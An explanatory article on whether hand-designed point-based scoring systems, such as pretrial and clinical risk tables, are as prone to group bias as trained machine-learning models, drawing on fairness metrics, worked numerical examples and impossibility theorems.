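# Bias in hand-designed scoring systems compared with trained machine-learning models

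## How scores are built and what it means for one to be biased

A score is a number calculated from facts about a person, used to rank people or to place them above or below a cut-off. Courts use scores when deciding whom to hold before trial, hospitals use them to find the patients most likely to die, and lenders use them when accepting or refusing applicants. The practice is about a century old. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners in Illinois between 0 and 21 points for their criminal history and demographic traits, and used the total to estimate how likely each was to succeed on parole, according to *FasterRisk* (2022), a paper on computing scoring tables automatically.

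For most of that century, people either chose the points themselves or took them from a simple statistical fit. Machine learning added models with thousands of internal numbers that no person chose, and much of the public argument about biased algorithms concerns those models. It is less clear whether a score with points chosen by people can disadvantage a group just as readily. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives one reason to ask. It reviews the harms that follow when an agency turns its written rules into software, and finds that none originate in machine learning, although critics commonly blame it for them. Those harms are mostly programming errors and lost discretion, though, which are different from unequal treatment of groups.

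In its simplest form a score is a weighted sum:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x records a fact about the person, usually as 1 if true and 0 if false, and each w is the number of points for that fact. The decision-maker acts when z is above the cut-off. In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020) used the records of a large American prosecutor's office to build the following table, which estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date.

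| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 20 | 3 |
| Aged 21 to 30 | 2 |
| Aged 31 to 50 | 1 |
| Aged 51 or over | 0 |
| No earlier missed court date | 0 |
| One earlier missed court date | 2 |
| Two or more | 3 |

With a cut-off of 3.5, a 40-year-old who has missed one court date scores 3 and goes home to await trial, while a 25-year-old with the same record scores 4 and faces bail.

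Doctors use a similar table, CHADS₂, to estimate the risk of stroke. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke or near-stroke. The two tables were built in different ways, though a reader couldn't tell this from the tables alone. Ustun and Rudin (2016) report in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* that a panel of experts chose the variables and points of CHADS₂. The points in the court table came from a regression on tens of thousands of cases.

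### Four ways of setting the points

A *hand-designed score* is one whose inputs and points people chose from what they know, or adjusted until the results looked right. Such adjustment is common. In *Designing Fair Ranking Schemes*, Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2017) write that experts set a score's weights "usually in a subjective manner" and then keep tuning them. They imagine an admissions officer who gives equal weight to school grades and the SAT, the American college entrance test, and takes the top 500 applicants. The officer expects at least 200 women among them but finds 150. (Women scored about 25 points lower than men on the SAT in 2014.) Changing the weights to 0.55 for grades and 0.45 for the test brings at least 200 women into the top 500. No statistical procedure fitted either pair of weights to an outcome, and changing each weight by 0.05 changed who got at least 50 of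 the places.

Points that people pick by feel can work surprisingly well. The psychologist Robyn Dawes tried to predict how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students, using test scores, college grades and the selectivity of each student's college. His paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) reports that a formula with equal weights correlated .48 with the later ratings, compared with .38 for regression weights and .19 for the admissions committee's judgement (the last figure rests on only 23 students). Dawes explained that people are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. If he is right, people contribute a lot to any score, even when a computer sets the points, because they still choose what to count.

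Designers can also take the points from past human decisions, a method psychologists call judgmental bootstrapping or policy capturing. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes the steps: show an expert a set of cases (more than 100 if the cases are real), record the expert's prediction for each, and fit a regression to those predictions rather than to the actual outcomes. The resulting formula applies the expert's habits consistently. In the eleven comparisons Armstrong collected, such formulas beat unaided experts eight times, tied twice and lost once.

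Applying a judge's habit consistently does not help if the habit is wrong. Armstrong cites a study in which 15 psychiatrists judged which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated with a patient's "suspiciousness" at .49, but suspiciousness was almost uncorrelated with the assaults that followed (−.03). He also warns that an interviewer who thinks she is judging job skills may be responding to weight, looks or accent. If her decisions penalized an accent, a formula that reproduced them, with accent or a close proxy among its inputs, would penalize later applicants for it too. A score can copy a prejudice in this way whether someone designs it by hand, adjusting the points until the output agrees with old decisions, or fits it to those decisions with a regression.

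A *fitted scorecard* is a points table whose points come from a statistical procedure. The usual procedure is logistic regression, which estimates how much each fact raises or lowers the odds of some recorded outcome. That recorded outcome is the *label*: a missed court date, a re-arrest, a default on a loan. The regression produces awkward decimals, so designers rescale and round them. For SAPS II, a score for the risk of death in intensive care, the designers multiplied each coefficient by 10 and took the nearest whole number, as *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) records. Jung and colleagues used a rule with a fixed ceiling. After selecting a few inputs and running the regression on those alone, they set

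wⱼ = round(M × βⱼ / max|βᵢ|)

where βⱼ is the coefficient of input j and M is the most points that any input may earn. With M at 3 and two coefficients of 1.2 and 0.5, the inputs get 3 points and 1 point. They tested the method on 21 public datasets and measured how often a person with the outcome scored higher than a person without it. Rounding changed that figure by less than one percentage point.

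In a *trained model*, the data shape the form of the calculation as well as its numbers. In the table above, one earlier missed court date adds two points for every defendant. In a random forest, a program builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits picked from the data, and averages their answers. A missed date can then count heavily for a young defendant on a new charge and hardly at all for an older one. Boosted trees and neural networks can also let the effect of one input depend on the others. This flexibility brings some accuracy, but nobody can read a forest of 1,000 trees. On the same 21 datasets, a forest of that size ranked pairs of people correctly 92% of the time on average, against 87% for tables with at most five inputs, though the forest could also use every available input.

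Real systems mix these methods. None of the well-known tables discussed in the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) came purely from an algorithm. People built some from expertise alone, and others by rounding regression coefficients and picking inputs by hand. The court table is also a mixture, since people chose its inputs and a regression set the points. When Jung and colleagues let the algorithm choose five inputs, it gave three points for unstable housing and anything from −3 to 2 for the type of defence lawyer. They thought such inputs were open to challenge, since points for unstable housing could hurt poorer defendants. After talking with experts in the prosecutor's office, they kept only age and missed court dates.

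The Public Safety Assessment, which Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use statewide for pretrial decisions, relies on human judgment after the score is calculated. Researchers derived it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by APPR, which supports courts in using it. Each factor's points depend on the strength of its statistical relationship with the outcome. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, each locality must write its own matrix for turning scores into release conditions, so two counties can treat people with identical scores differently.

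*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a method in which a large language model proposes yes-or-no rules. A separate program tests the rules against patient records and keeps a few, each worth one point. One resulting checklist, for cystic fibrosis patients, has four rules and marks anyone with two or more points as high risk. It looks like something a doctor wrote by hand, although a trained model proposed the rules and the program used data to select them. "Rule-based" and "learned" are therefore two ends of a scale, and one system can sit at different places on it for its inputs, its points, its cut-off and the action that follows.

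### What bias can mean

The narrowest complaint against a score is that it uses group membership explicitly, for example by giving points for being male or for belonging to a particular race. Jung and colleagues left race out of their models for legal and policy reasons, as most designers now do. Race can still influence a score through *proxies*, which are other inputs correlated with group membership, such as postcode. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that many inputs, each only faintly related to a person's group, can together identify the group with high accuracy, so a model with enough inputs can in effect recover the information its designers removed. A short scoring table has fewer inputs to combine in this way, but one strong proxy is enough, and a person can choose it deliberately. Asudeh and colleagues note that American colleges once gave heavy weight to "legacy",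 an applicant's family connection to the college, to limit the number of Jewish students.

Other complaints concern results. The *flag rate* is the share of a group that scores above the cut-off. Unequal flag rates are the easiest disparity to measure because they don't require data on what happened to people afterwards, but without that data they are hard to interpret. If the outcome occurs more often in one group than in another, a good score will flag the two groups at different rates. Equal rates can also hide unfair treatment. *Classification* describes a hypothetical firm that hires the same share of two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other.

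The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the score flags. Where a flag means detention or an inspection, these people are detained or inspected needlessly. Where a flag brings help, the *false negative rate*, which is the share of people with the outcome whom the score misses, matters more.

*Calibration* compares people with the same score, rather than people with the same outcome. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same outcome rate whatever their group. When calibration fails, a judge or doctor who assumes that the same score means the same risk in every group will misjudge the risk for at least one of them. Rounding can also weaken the overall match between scores and outcomes. On hospital data about seizures, Ustun and Rudin found an average gap between predicted and observed risk of 12.2 percentage points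 for one rounding method, compared with 2.5 for a table that their algorithm had optimised directly in whole numbers.

Calculating false positive rates or calibration means treating the recorded outcome as the truth. *Label bias* occurs when the gap between a label and what it stands for differs between groups. Police never see many crimes and choose whom to arrest for the ones they do see, so arrest records reflect crime unevenly. A score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate the criminality of a heavily policed group. Label bias also affects a hand-designed score, even one that wasn't fitted to a label, when someone uses arrest records to tune its points or check whether it works.

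In law, *indirect discrimination* occurs when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The closest concept in the United States is disparate impact. Unlike the statistical measures, indirect discrimination depends on whether the rule is justified, so an unequal flag rate only starts the legal argument, and the employer or agency can then try to justify the rule.

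A score can pass one of these tests and fail another. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Toward a Fairness-Aware Scoring System for Algorithmic Decision-Making* with six hypothetical patients who have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and several hypothetical scores that select patients for urgent treatment. Two of the scores, D1 and D2, behave as follows.

| Patient | Sex | Died | D1 flags | D2 flags |
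|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Male | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Male | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Female | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Female | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | Female | No | Yes | No |

D2 flags two of the three men and two of the three women, so it passes the test of equal flag rates. However, it is right about every woman but misses one of the two men who died and flags the one who lived. Its false positive rate is therefore 100% for men and 0% for women. D1 has equal flag rates and equal error rates, so it is unbiased on these measures, but it is less accurate overall. It is wrong about four of the six patients, two of each sex, compared with two for D2.

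Yang and colleagues then checked five sepsis scores that hospitals use, none of which takes the patient's sex as an input. SAPS II flagged men and women at rates within 0.7 percentage points of each other. Among patients who went on to die, however, the share it failed to flag was more than 11 points higher for men than for women. The exact size of this gap should be treated with some caution, because the figures come from a single intensive-care database and the researchers use them to motivate their own method. The pattern is the same as in D2, and it arose in a points table that any doctor can read. Some of these conflicts are unavoidable, because when the outcome is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect score generally cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates.

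### Three questions in one

Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether hand-designed scores are as biased as trained models, because they may be answering different questions.

One sound example is enough to show that a hand-designed score can be biased. The body mass index, weight divided by the square of height, is a formula that nobody trained, and *Classification* points out that it tends to overstate risk for tall people. But height is not a protected characteristic in most places, so the cases that count involve race, sex, nationality and the like.

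It is much harder to establish whether the bias is as large as a trained model's on the same task. The comparison requires the same people, the same label and comparable cut-offs, because moving the cut-off alone changes every flag rate and false positive rate. Comparing an unfair points table in one city with an unfair neural network in another is almost no help, however well documented each is. The answer may also depend on the measure, since a trained model could be better calibrated but have a larger gap in false positives.

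Publishing a hand-designed score can make some biases easier to find and repair, since anyone can recompute a person's total and object to a line in the table. A reader of the court table sees at once that it penalises the young. But working out how often it flags Black and white defendants who would have turned up for trial requires data on defendants, because the answer depends on who has missed court dates before. Similarly, the admissions officer in the example from Asudeh and colleagues could see the weights from the start, but saw the shortage of women only after ranking real applicants.

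## The routes by which bias enters a score, and which of them need learning

Researchers were cataloguing biased software well before machine learning was in common use. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems*, which defines a system as biased if it discriminates systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. Asudeh and colleagues still used this definition two decades later. Under it, a program that fails at random is unreliable but not biased, because its failures aren't systematic. A lender that turns away people with long records of missed payments does discriminate, but most people wouldn't call it unfair.

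Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias by its origin. *Pre-existing bias* exists in institutions or in a designer's own attitudes before anyone writes the code. One of their examples is a loan-advice program that marks applicants down for living in "undesirable" areas. Another is a program that applied the British Nationality Act of 1981. Under that Act, a child of unmarried parents could not get citizenship through the father, so software that accurately followed the Act also disadvantaged these children.

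*Technical bias* comes from the limits of the tools, or from reducing something imprecise to a fixed procedure. In the 1980s, American travel agents booked flights through reservation systems that airlines owned. The software had to list flights in some order, and agents mostly booked from the first screen, so airlines whose flights were listed later lost business. Similarly, if a hospital uses a faulty random-number generator to choose patients for a scarce drug, and it picks too often from near the end of the list, the patients listed there get more than their share.

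*Emergent bias* appears only once a system is in use, when its users or the society around it change. The procedure that matches American medical graduates to hospitals dates from the early 1950s, when nearly all the graduates were men. It had no good way to place two graduates married to each other. This hardly mattered until many women entered medicine, and then couples did worse than single applicants.

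People wrote the rules for these programs, and none of them learned from data. All three kinds of bias can therefore occur in a points table, and it is still an open question what learning adds.

### Data mining as a source of discrimination

The best-known answer comes from the legal literature. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014; final version in the California Law Review, 2016) examined data mining, in which a computer searches records for patterns that predict an outcome. They wrote that an algorithm "is only as good as the data it works with". In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained data mining step by step to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, using hiring as the example.

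An employer that wants a computer to find "good" applicants must first define "good" in measurable terms, and each definition may favour different groups. The computer then generalises from the records of past employees, which may reflect old prejudice or include very few people from some groups. The recorded details may be too coarse to judge everyone equally well. Some details that do predict performance may also be closely correlated with race or sex. An employer who wants to discriminate can also hide the intention behind innocent-looking inputs, which Barocas and Selbst call masking. They worried less about masking than about the other routes, because intentional discrimination is already hard to prove without it.

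Only one of these mechanisms, generalising from past examples, requires machine learning. A committee that writes a points table also has to decide what "good" means, works from limited facts, and may pick facts correlated with race. The legacy preference in American college admissions was a form of masking that used a hand-set weight. Barocas and Selbst did not set out to compare data mining with written rules, so their list does not show that these dangers are peculiar to machine learning, though people often cite it that way.

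### From the choice of target to the use of the score

Anyone who builds a score has to choose what it should measure, which facts count, how to record those facts, how many points each earns, where to set the cut-off, and what happens to the people above it.

The choice of target can do harm before any data are used. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, Stanford's hospital system wrote a points formula to decide which staff got the first doses. Brookings' *Why AI is just automation*, by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, recounts that the formula gave far more weight to the risk of dying once infected than to the risk of becoming infected. Senior staff, some of them working from home, came ahead of young doctors on the wards, and only five of the hospital's 1,300 residents were in the first group. After people complained, a review added two more residents.

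A widely cited trained score went wrong at the same step. It was meant to find patients in an American healthcare system who would benefit from extra care, and its developers chose healthcare costs as the label. Black patients had lower costs than other equally ill patients because they sought and received less care, so the score underestimated their need. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* questions this account, since the healthcare system may really have wanted to cut costs, in which case the label matched its goal and the goal itself was the problem.

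Training has one advantage here, because developers must state their target, whereas people who assign points by hand can leave it vague. The same textbook describes research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on hand-written priority rules for American housing assistance. Housing authorities rarely explained why they put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic purpose.

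The next choice is which facts to count. A person writing a table can include only proxies that come to mind. One is the reputation of an applicant's university. Employers give it great weight although it may reveal little about skill, and members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious universities less often. A trained model can also find proxies that nobody chose. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance can stand in for race, and Barocas and Selbst report that Evolv removed it. The company could do so because distance was a single input with an obvious connection to race. A combination of 30 purchases and browsing habits that carried the same information would be harder to notice.

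More inputs can also reduce bias. A five-line table gives everyone who matches on its five facts the same score, and if those facts suit the majority best, it assesses minorities more crudely. Barocas and Selbst note that some recruiters used new sources of data to find skilled people whom a search by credentials would have missed, which made employers' workforces more diverse. A short hand-written table can't easily identify such people.

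Mistakes in recording the facts pass into both hand-designed and learned scores. One American state used software to decide which people with illnesses would get a paid caregiver. The form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered "none" for an amputee. A human reading the file would have seen at once that the entry was absurd, but the fixed formula had no input for the missing fact.

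A trained model can also become biased by *copying biased labels*, because its labels, too, are records that someone made. If managers have underrated disabled employees who did equally good work, a model trained on their ratings will underrate disabled applicants, and nothing in the data can correct the error. Training can also introduce bias when there is *too little data on a group*. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer with few older employees, whose best older workers have different backgrounds from its best younger ones. A procedure that minimises total error will mostly learn what makes a good young employee. A designer who has known only young colleagues could make the same mistake out of ignorance.

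People who set the points themselves may *write a stereotype as points*. Asudeh and colleagues feared discrimination more from subjectively chosen weights than from algorithmic bias alone, and their experiment gives some idea of how easily such weights go wrong. They took a dataset of 6,889 people from a journalistic investigation of criminal risk scores and ranked the people on three facts, using 100 random sets of weights. Forty-eight of the 100 rankings failed a fairness test that required African Americans, who were about half the dataset, to make up no more than 60% of the top 30%.

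For each set of weights that failed, Asudeh and colleagues found a similar set that passed, and in 38 cases the two were very similar. But when they ranked people by age and juvenile offences and limited the share of younger people at the top, only sets that gave age almost no weight could pass. If an input is nearly the same as group membership, adjusting its weight more or less means removing it. These tests check only who ranks near the top, not how many people a ranking would wrongly flag.

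Hand-set points also typically go untested. Fitting a model requires a label, which can then be used to measure how well the model predicts it. But a committee can agree on a table of points and put it into use without ever learning whether the people it flags differ from anyone else.

Hand-designed scores and trained models differ least in how their cut-offs are set. A trained model produces a number, but a person still has to choose the cut-off, usually according to how many inspectors or hospital beds are available. Enforcing a cut-off strictly has mixed effects on fairness. Kroll observes that a banker with discretion can lend to a promising applicant who misses the formal threshold, but that such favours tend to go to the well-connected.

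Bias can also enter after the score is finished. A fact that once indicated something may stop doing so, but a hand-designed score keeps counting it until somebody edits the table. A trained model also becomes outdated if nobody updates it. Updating it creates a different danger, because the new training data may reflect the model's own results. If a model sends police to certain streets, they will observe more crime there and make more arrests, and those arrests become the data for the next version. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that this can happen even when the predictions are accurate.

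Four of the routes above depend on fitting the score to data: finding unchosen proxies, copying biased labels, having too little data on a group, and retraining on the score's own results. They can affect any fitted score, however simple. A six-line scorecard fitted to records can copy a biased label as faithfully as a neural network can.

### One rule, written and then learned

An invented example illustrates several of these routes with exact numbers. An agency pays grants to 20,000 students, half in group A and half in group B. In each group, 4% commit fraud, and fraud is unrelated to anything else known about a student. In group B, 50% of students live near their parents and 60% take a vocational course, compared with 20% and 30% in group A. Within each group, these two traits are independent.

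Suppose an official suspects that students who claim to have left home but live near their parents are lying, and thinks that vocational students cheat more. Among students who claim to have left home, the score therefore gives one point for living near their parents and one for being in vocational education, and the agency inspects everyone with two points. This example resembles the score that the Dutch student-finance agency used from 2012 to 2023, which *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines.

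Both facts are true of 6% of students in A (0.2 × 0.3), or 600 students, and 30% in B (0.5 × 0.6), or 3,000. Because fraud is unrelated to the facts, they are true of honest students at the same rates, so the false positive rates are also 6% and 30%. An honest student in B is five times as likely to be inspected as one in A. The agency finds 144 frauds in its 3,600 inspections (4%), as many as it would expect if it chose 3,600 students at random.

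The score is nevertheless perfectly calibrated. The fraud rate is 4% in both groups at every score, whether two points, one or none. An auditor who checked only calibration between groups would find nothing wrong. Lowering the cut-off to one point would raise the false positive rates to 44% for A and 80% for B, which would widen the gap in percentage points but reduce the ratio.

Now suppose the agency replaces the official's table with a trained model. The result depends on which records the model learns from.

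| Facts about the student | Group A | Group B | Actual frauds | Frauds on record after the written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near parents and vocational | 600 | 3,000 | 144 | 144 |
| Near parents only | 1,400 | 2,000 | 136 | 0 |
| Vocational only | 2,400 | 3,000 | 216 | 0 |
| Neither | 5,600 | 2,000 | 304 | 0 |

If the agency first inspects students at random, the expected fraud rate is 4% in every row. The model finds no pattern and drops the rule, though in a small sample it might find one by chance. Among 2,000 random inspections, about 360 students would have both facts. Typically 14 of them would be frauds, but 7 or 22 would not be very surprising. Testing the model on students whose records it had not used would usually show that such a pattern was due to chance.

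If the agency instead trains the model on its existing files, it has inspection results only for students to whom both facts apply. Suppose it counts everyone else as honest. The recorded fraud rate is then 4% in the first row and zero in the other three, so any competent learning method will rank the first row highest. A decision tree would do this by splitting on the two facts, and a logistic regression by giving points to each. With the same inspection budget, the model picks the same 3,600 students as the official did, 3,000 of them from B.

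The copy would also appear to catch 100% of fraud, because every fraud in the files belongs to a student it flags. It actually catches 144 of 800 cases, or 18%. Next year's inspections will produce the same sort of file, and retraining on it will produce the same rule. In this example the loop preserves the disparity without widening it.

A person made the decisive mistake by treating students who were never inspected as honest. If the agency had left those students out, everyone in the training data would have lived near home and taken a vocational course, so the model would have had no one to compare them with and could neither have learned the rule nor rejected it. A human analyst could make the same mistake by looking through the files, noticing that every known fraudster fit that description, and concluding that the official had been right.

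### The case that learning is different in kind

Some writers accept that written rules can be biased but think machine learning changes the nature of the problem. They usually cite scale, opacity or proxies.

Scale is the weakest of these grounds. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* warns that an AI tool could take past discrimination and apply it as a rule "at staggering scale and speed". This distinguishes AI tools from human clerks, whose prejudices differ and partly cancel out, but not from a points table, which is also a rule and runs as fast as any model once it is in software. The official's table flagged 3,000 students in B, and it would have flagged 300,000 in a country a hundred times larger. Training may increase scale indirectly, by encouraging people to automate decisions they would otherwise have left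 to individual judgement.

Opacity is a more serious problem. Barocas and Selbst point out that programmers rarely choose this kind of discrimination. It usually emerges from the data, so its cause can be exceptionally hard to trace or to explain to a judge. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* makes a related argument that people who write criteria can debate each one and bring in considerations such as need, while the debate over a trained model is mostly limited to the choice of target. In the example, a student representative on the committee could have objected to the point for living near one's parents, but nobody would have had that opportunity with a model that used 200 inputs.

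Reading the rule would not have revealed the harm, though. The two lines of the table mention neither group, and the rates of 6% and 30% come from where students live and what they study. The legal scholar Anupam Chander argues in *The Racist Algorithm* that the image of a "black box" misdiagnoses discrimination by algorithms and sends people on an "often-quixotic" search for transparency. He seems right about diagnosis in this example, since someone who saw only the list of flagged students and their groups would learn more than someone who saw only the rule. Learned models can also be readable. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) describes a method that restricts boosted trees to one split each and adds them up into a points table that a person can work out by hand.

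Proxy discrimination is the strongest case for a route that needs learning. In a 2020 law article, Prince and Schwarcz define it narrowly, as a neutral-looking practice that is useful to the decision-maker at least partly *because* it disadvantages a protected group. They write that this took intent in the past, as when a firm used postcodes to avoid customers of a particular race. But if group membership helps to predict what the firm cares about, the firm can discriminate by proxy without realising it, knowing only that the practice works. For this reason, they call AI and big data "game changers".

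The student example supports these points in two ways. Suppose first that the agency forbids course and distance from parents as inputs but trains a model on the old files. Those files record 120 frauds in B and 24 in A, so B appears to commit fraud five times as often. Suppose the model also uses neighbourhood, and that 80% of B and 20% of A live in the eastern half of the city, regardless of their course or distance from their parents. The files then contain about 101 frauds from the east and 43 from the west, with 10,000 students in each half. The model ranks the east higher, and if the agency inspects 3,600 eastern students at random, the false positive rates are 7.2% for A and 28.8% for B. This is almost the original disparity even though the model uses neither of the original inputs, whereas deleting them from the written rule would have ended the disparity.

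Suppose next that the files are perfect, but that fraud really does differ between the groups, at 3% in A and 5% in B, perhaps because B is poorer. Within each group, the two facts are still unrelated to fraud. A model trained on a large random sample without access to group membership will learn that 4.7% of students with both facts commit fraud, compared with 3.5% of students with neither, because most students with both facts belong to B. It will therefore reproduce the official's rule without having been trained on the official's files. This time the rule is slightly useful, finding 168 frauds in 3,600 inspections where a lottery would find 144. To find those 24 extra cases, the agency again flags 6% of honest students in A and 30% in B.

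## What mathematics shows about simple scores and about any score

When an outcome is more common in one group than in another, as fraud was in the last version of the student example, some disparities follow from arithmetic, whether the score is designed by hand or produced by a neural network. Other results depend on the form of the score, and one of them seems to count against short, simple rules in particular.

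### Conflicts that no score can avoid

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, took up a quarrel over whether COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants, was biased against Black people. She showed that four rates always fit together in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the outcome rate, the share of a group that has the predicted outcome. FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The equation holds for any group, score and cut-off because all four rates come from the same counts of people.

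Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups, but the outcome rate is 50% in one and 30% in the other. The false positive rates must then be 43% (1 × 0.667 × 0.65) and 19% (0.429 × 0.667 × 0.65). Among 600 people from the first group and 1,000 from the second, 300 in each set have the outcome, and the score flags 195 of them. Because only 60% of its flags are correct, it also flags 130 people without the outcome in each set. The false positive rate is therefore 130 out of 300 in the first group and 130 out of 700 in the second.

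A designer can remove this gap only by creating a different one between the groups. To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 19% with the same PPV, the score would have to miss 72% of the people in that group who have the outcome, compared with 35% in the other. If the designer instead gave both groups a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 35%, a flag would be correct 68% of the time in the first group and 48% in the second.

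A score that predicts better wrongly flags far fewer people in both groups. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the false positive rates fall to 20% and 9%. The ratio between the two rates stays at 2.3, however, because it depends only on the outcome rates when both groups have the same PPV and FNR.

Chouldechova also calculated how such a gap affects punishment when a flag brings a harsher penalty. The average difference in penalty equals the extra penalty for a flag multiplied by the difference in the chance of being flagged. If a flag adds ten days in jail, people in the first group who would not have reoffended spend, on average, about two and a half days longer there than their counterparts in the second group.

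Equal PPV differs slightly from calibration. Two groups can have the same outcome rate at every score, but if the flagged members of one group mostly have very high scores, its flags will be correct more often. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can meet three conditions together only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal outcome rates. The first condition is calibration, meaning that the score, read as a probability, matches the outcome rate in each group. The second is that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people without the outcome do too.

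The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which can be rearranged as:

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With outcome rates of 50% and 30%, x must equal both 1 − y and 0.43 × (1 − y), which is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, so that everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score nearly meets the conditions, either it predicts nearly perfectly or the outcome rates are nearly equal.

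All of this holds no matter who or what produced the score. Kleinberg and colleagues write that it is equally true of "an algorithm or … a system of human decision-makers". Unequal false positive rates between groups in a trained model are therefore weak evidence against training, unless a hand-designed score for the same people would have had a smaller gap.

Unequal error rates are sometimes avoidable despite the theorem. In the first version of the student example, fraud was equally common in both groups, so the official's false positive rates did not have to differ. A lottery with as many inspections would have given both groups a rate of 18%. Also, p is the *recorded* outcome rate. If it differs between groups only because the police arrest members of one group more readily, better records might remove the conflict.

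### The case against simple rules

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simplifying a rule can make it less fair as well as less accurate. Many people expect a short rule to be fairer than a complicated one, even if it is less accurate.

In this model, a college chooses among applicants from an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D. Each applicant has a true value, such as how well they would do at the college. Applicants with identical features have the same true value, whatever their group. D is disadvantaged because its members less often have the features that go with high value. More exactly, the ratio of A applicants to D applicants rises with every step up in true value.

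A simple score uses some features and ignores the rest. It sorts applicants into *cells*, each containing everyone with the same values for the features it uses, and each person's score is the average true value of their cell. The college admits people from the highest cell downwards until it runs out of places. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge the result by its *efficiency*, which is the average true value of the people admitted, and its *equity*, which is the share of them who come from D.

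Their first theorem is that if a simple score puts people of different value in the same cell, some other score is at least as efficient and as equitable for every number of places, and strictly better on both for at least one number.

For example, suppose a college has 50 places and 100 applicants with the same grades. Strong essays came from 40 of the 60 applicants in group A and 10 of the 40 in group D. An applicant with a strong essay is worth 1, and one with a weak essay is worth 0.5.

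| How the college fills 50 places | Average quality | Places for D |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays and draws lots | 0.75 | 20 |
| Takes D's ten strong essays first, then draws lots | 0.78 | 23 |
| Reads every essay and takes the strong ones | 1.00 | 10 |
| Ignores essays but prefers group A | 0.83 | 0 |

If a college ignores essays, the ten best applicants from D have no way to stand out. Moving these applicants to the front of the queue raises both measures, as the second row shows.

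The proof generalises this move. Because group membership does not affect value, the best people in any cell that mixes the two groups include some from D, and the new score can rank a few of them higher. The harder case is when a score already puts A and D in separate cells. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that such a score must rank some applicant from A above an applicant from D with identical features, and that correcting this improves both measures. The correction may have to move only some of a set of identical applicants, which in practice means choosing them by lottery.

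However, the better score need not be the most accurate one. Reading every essay gives the highest quality in the table but halves D's places, because strong essays are rarer in D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge this with a similar example. In the essay example, any rule that ignores group membership and raises average quality must reduce D's places. A college that replaced its simple rule with an accurate, group-blind trained model would therefore leave D worse off, and the theorem does not imply otherwise.

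In their second theorem, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that whenever a group-blind score puts people of different value in the same cell, letting the score use group membership raises efficiency and lowers equity. If the college knows everyone's essay, it learns nothing more from an applicant's group. If it ignores essays, group membership helps predict quality, because applicants from A are worth 0.83 on average and those from D 0.63. A college that cares only about quality then has a reason to prefer applicants from A, and doing so shuts D out completely.

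They connect this to a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record relied on race instead.

The temptation to use group membership can be strongest when a score can include only one fact. Suppose an applicant is qualified if at least two of three facts are true, and each fact is true of 90% of group A and 10% of group D, independently of the others. The groups are the same size, and an employer wants to hire half of all applicants. If the employer hires everyone for whom one particular fact is true, 91% of those hired will be qualified. If the employer instead hires everyone in group A, 97% will be qualified, even though group membership has no bearing on anyone's ability.

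### What the theorems assume

The theorems apply only when each cell's score is its true average, and hand-set points may not meet that condition. The official in the student example had a suspicion but no averages. If the points put the cells in the wrong order, the result may be worse for D than the simple score in the theorem, or better if the designer favored D.

Points tables raise a further difficulty because they add up points for different traits, so people with different traits can get the same total. In the court table, a 19-year-old with no missed court dates, a 40-year-old with one and a 60-year-old with two all score 3. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave weighted sums as an open question because people with a given total do not necessarily have an average value that matches it. But a more general version of their first theorem covers any group-blind way of sorting people into cells,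 so it should apply to a points table if the totals at least put people in the order of their true averages.

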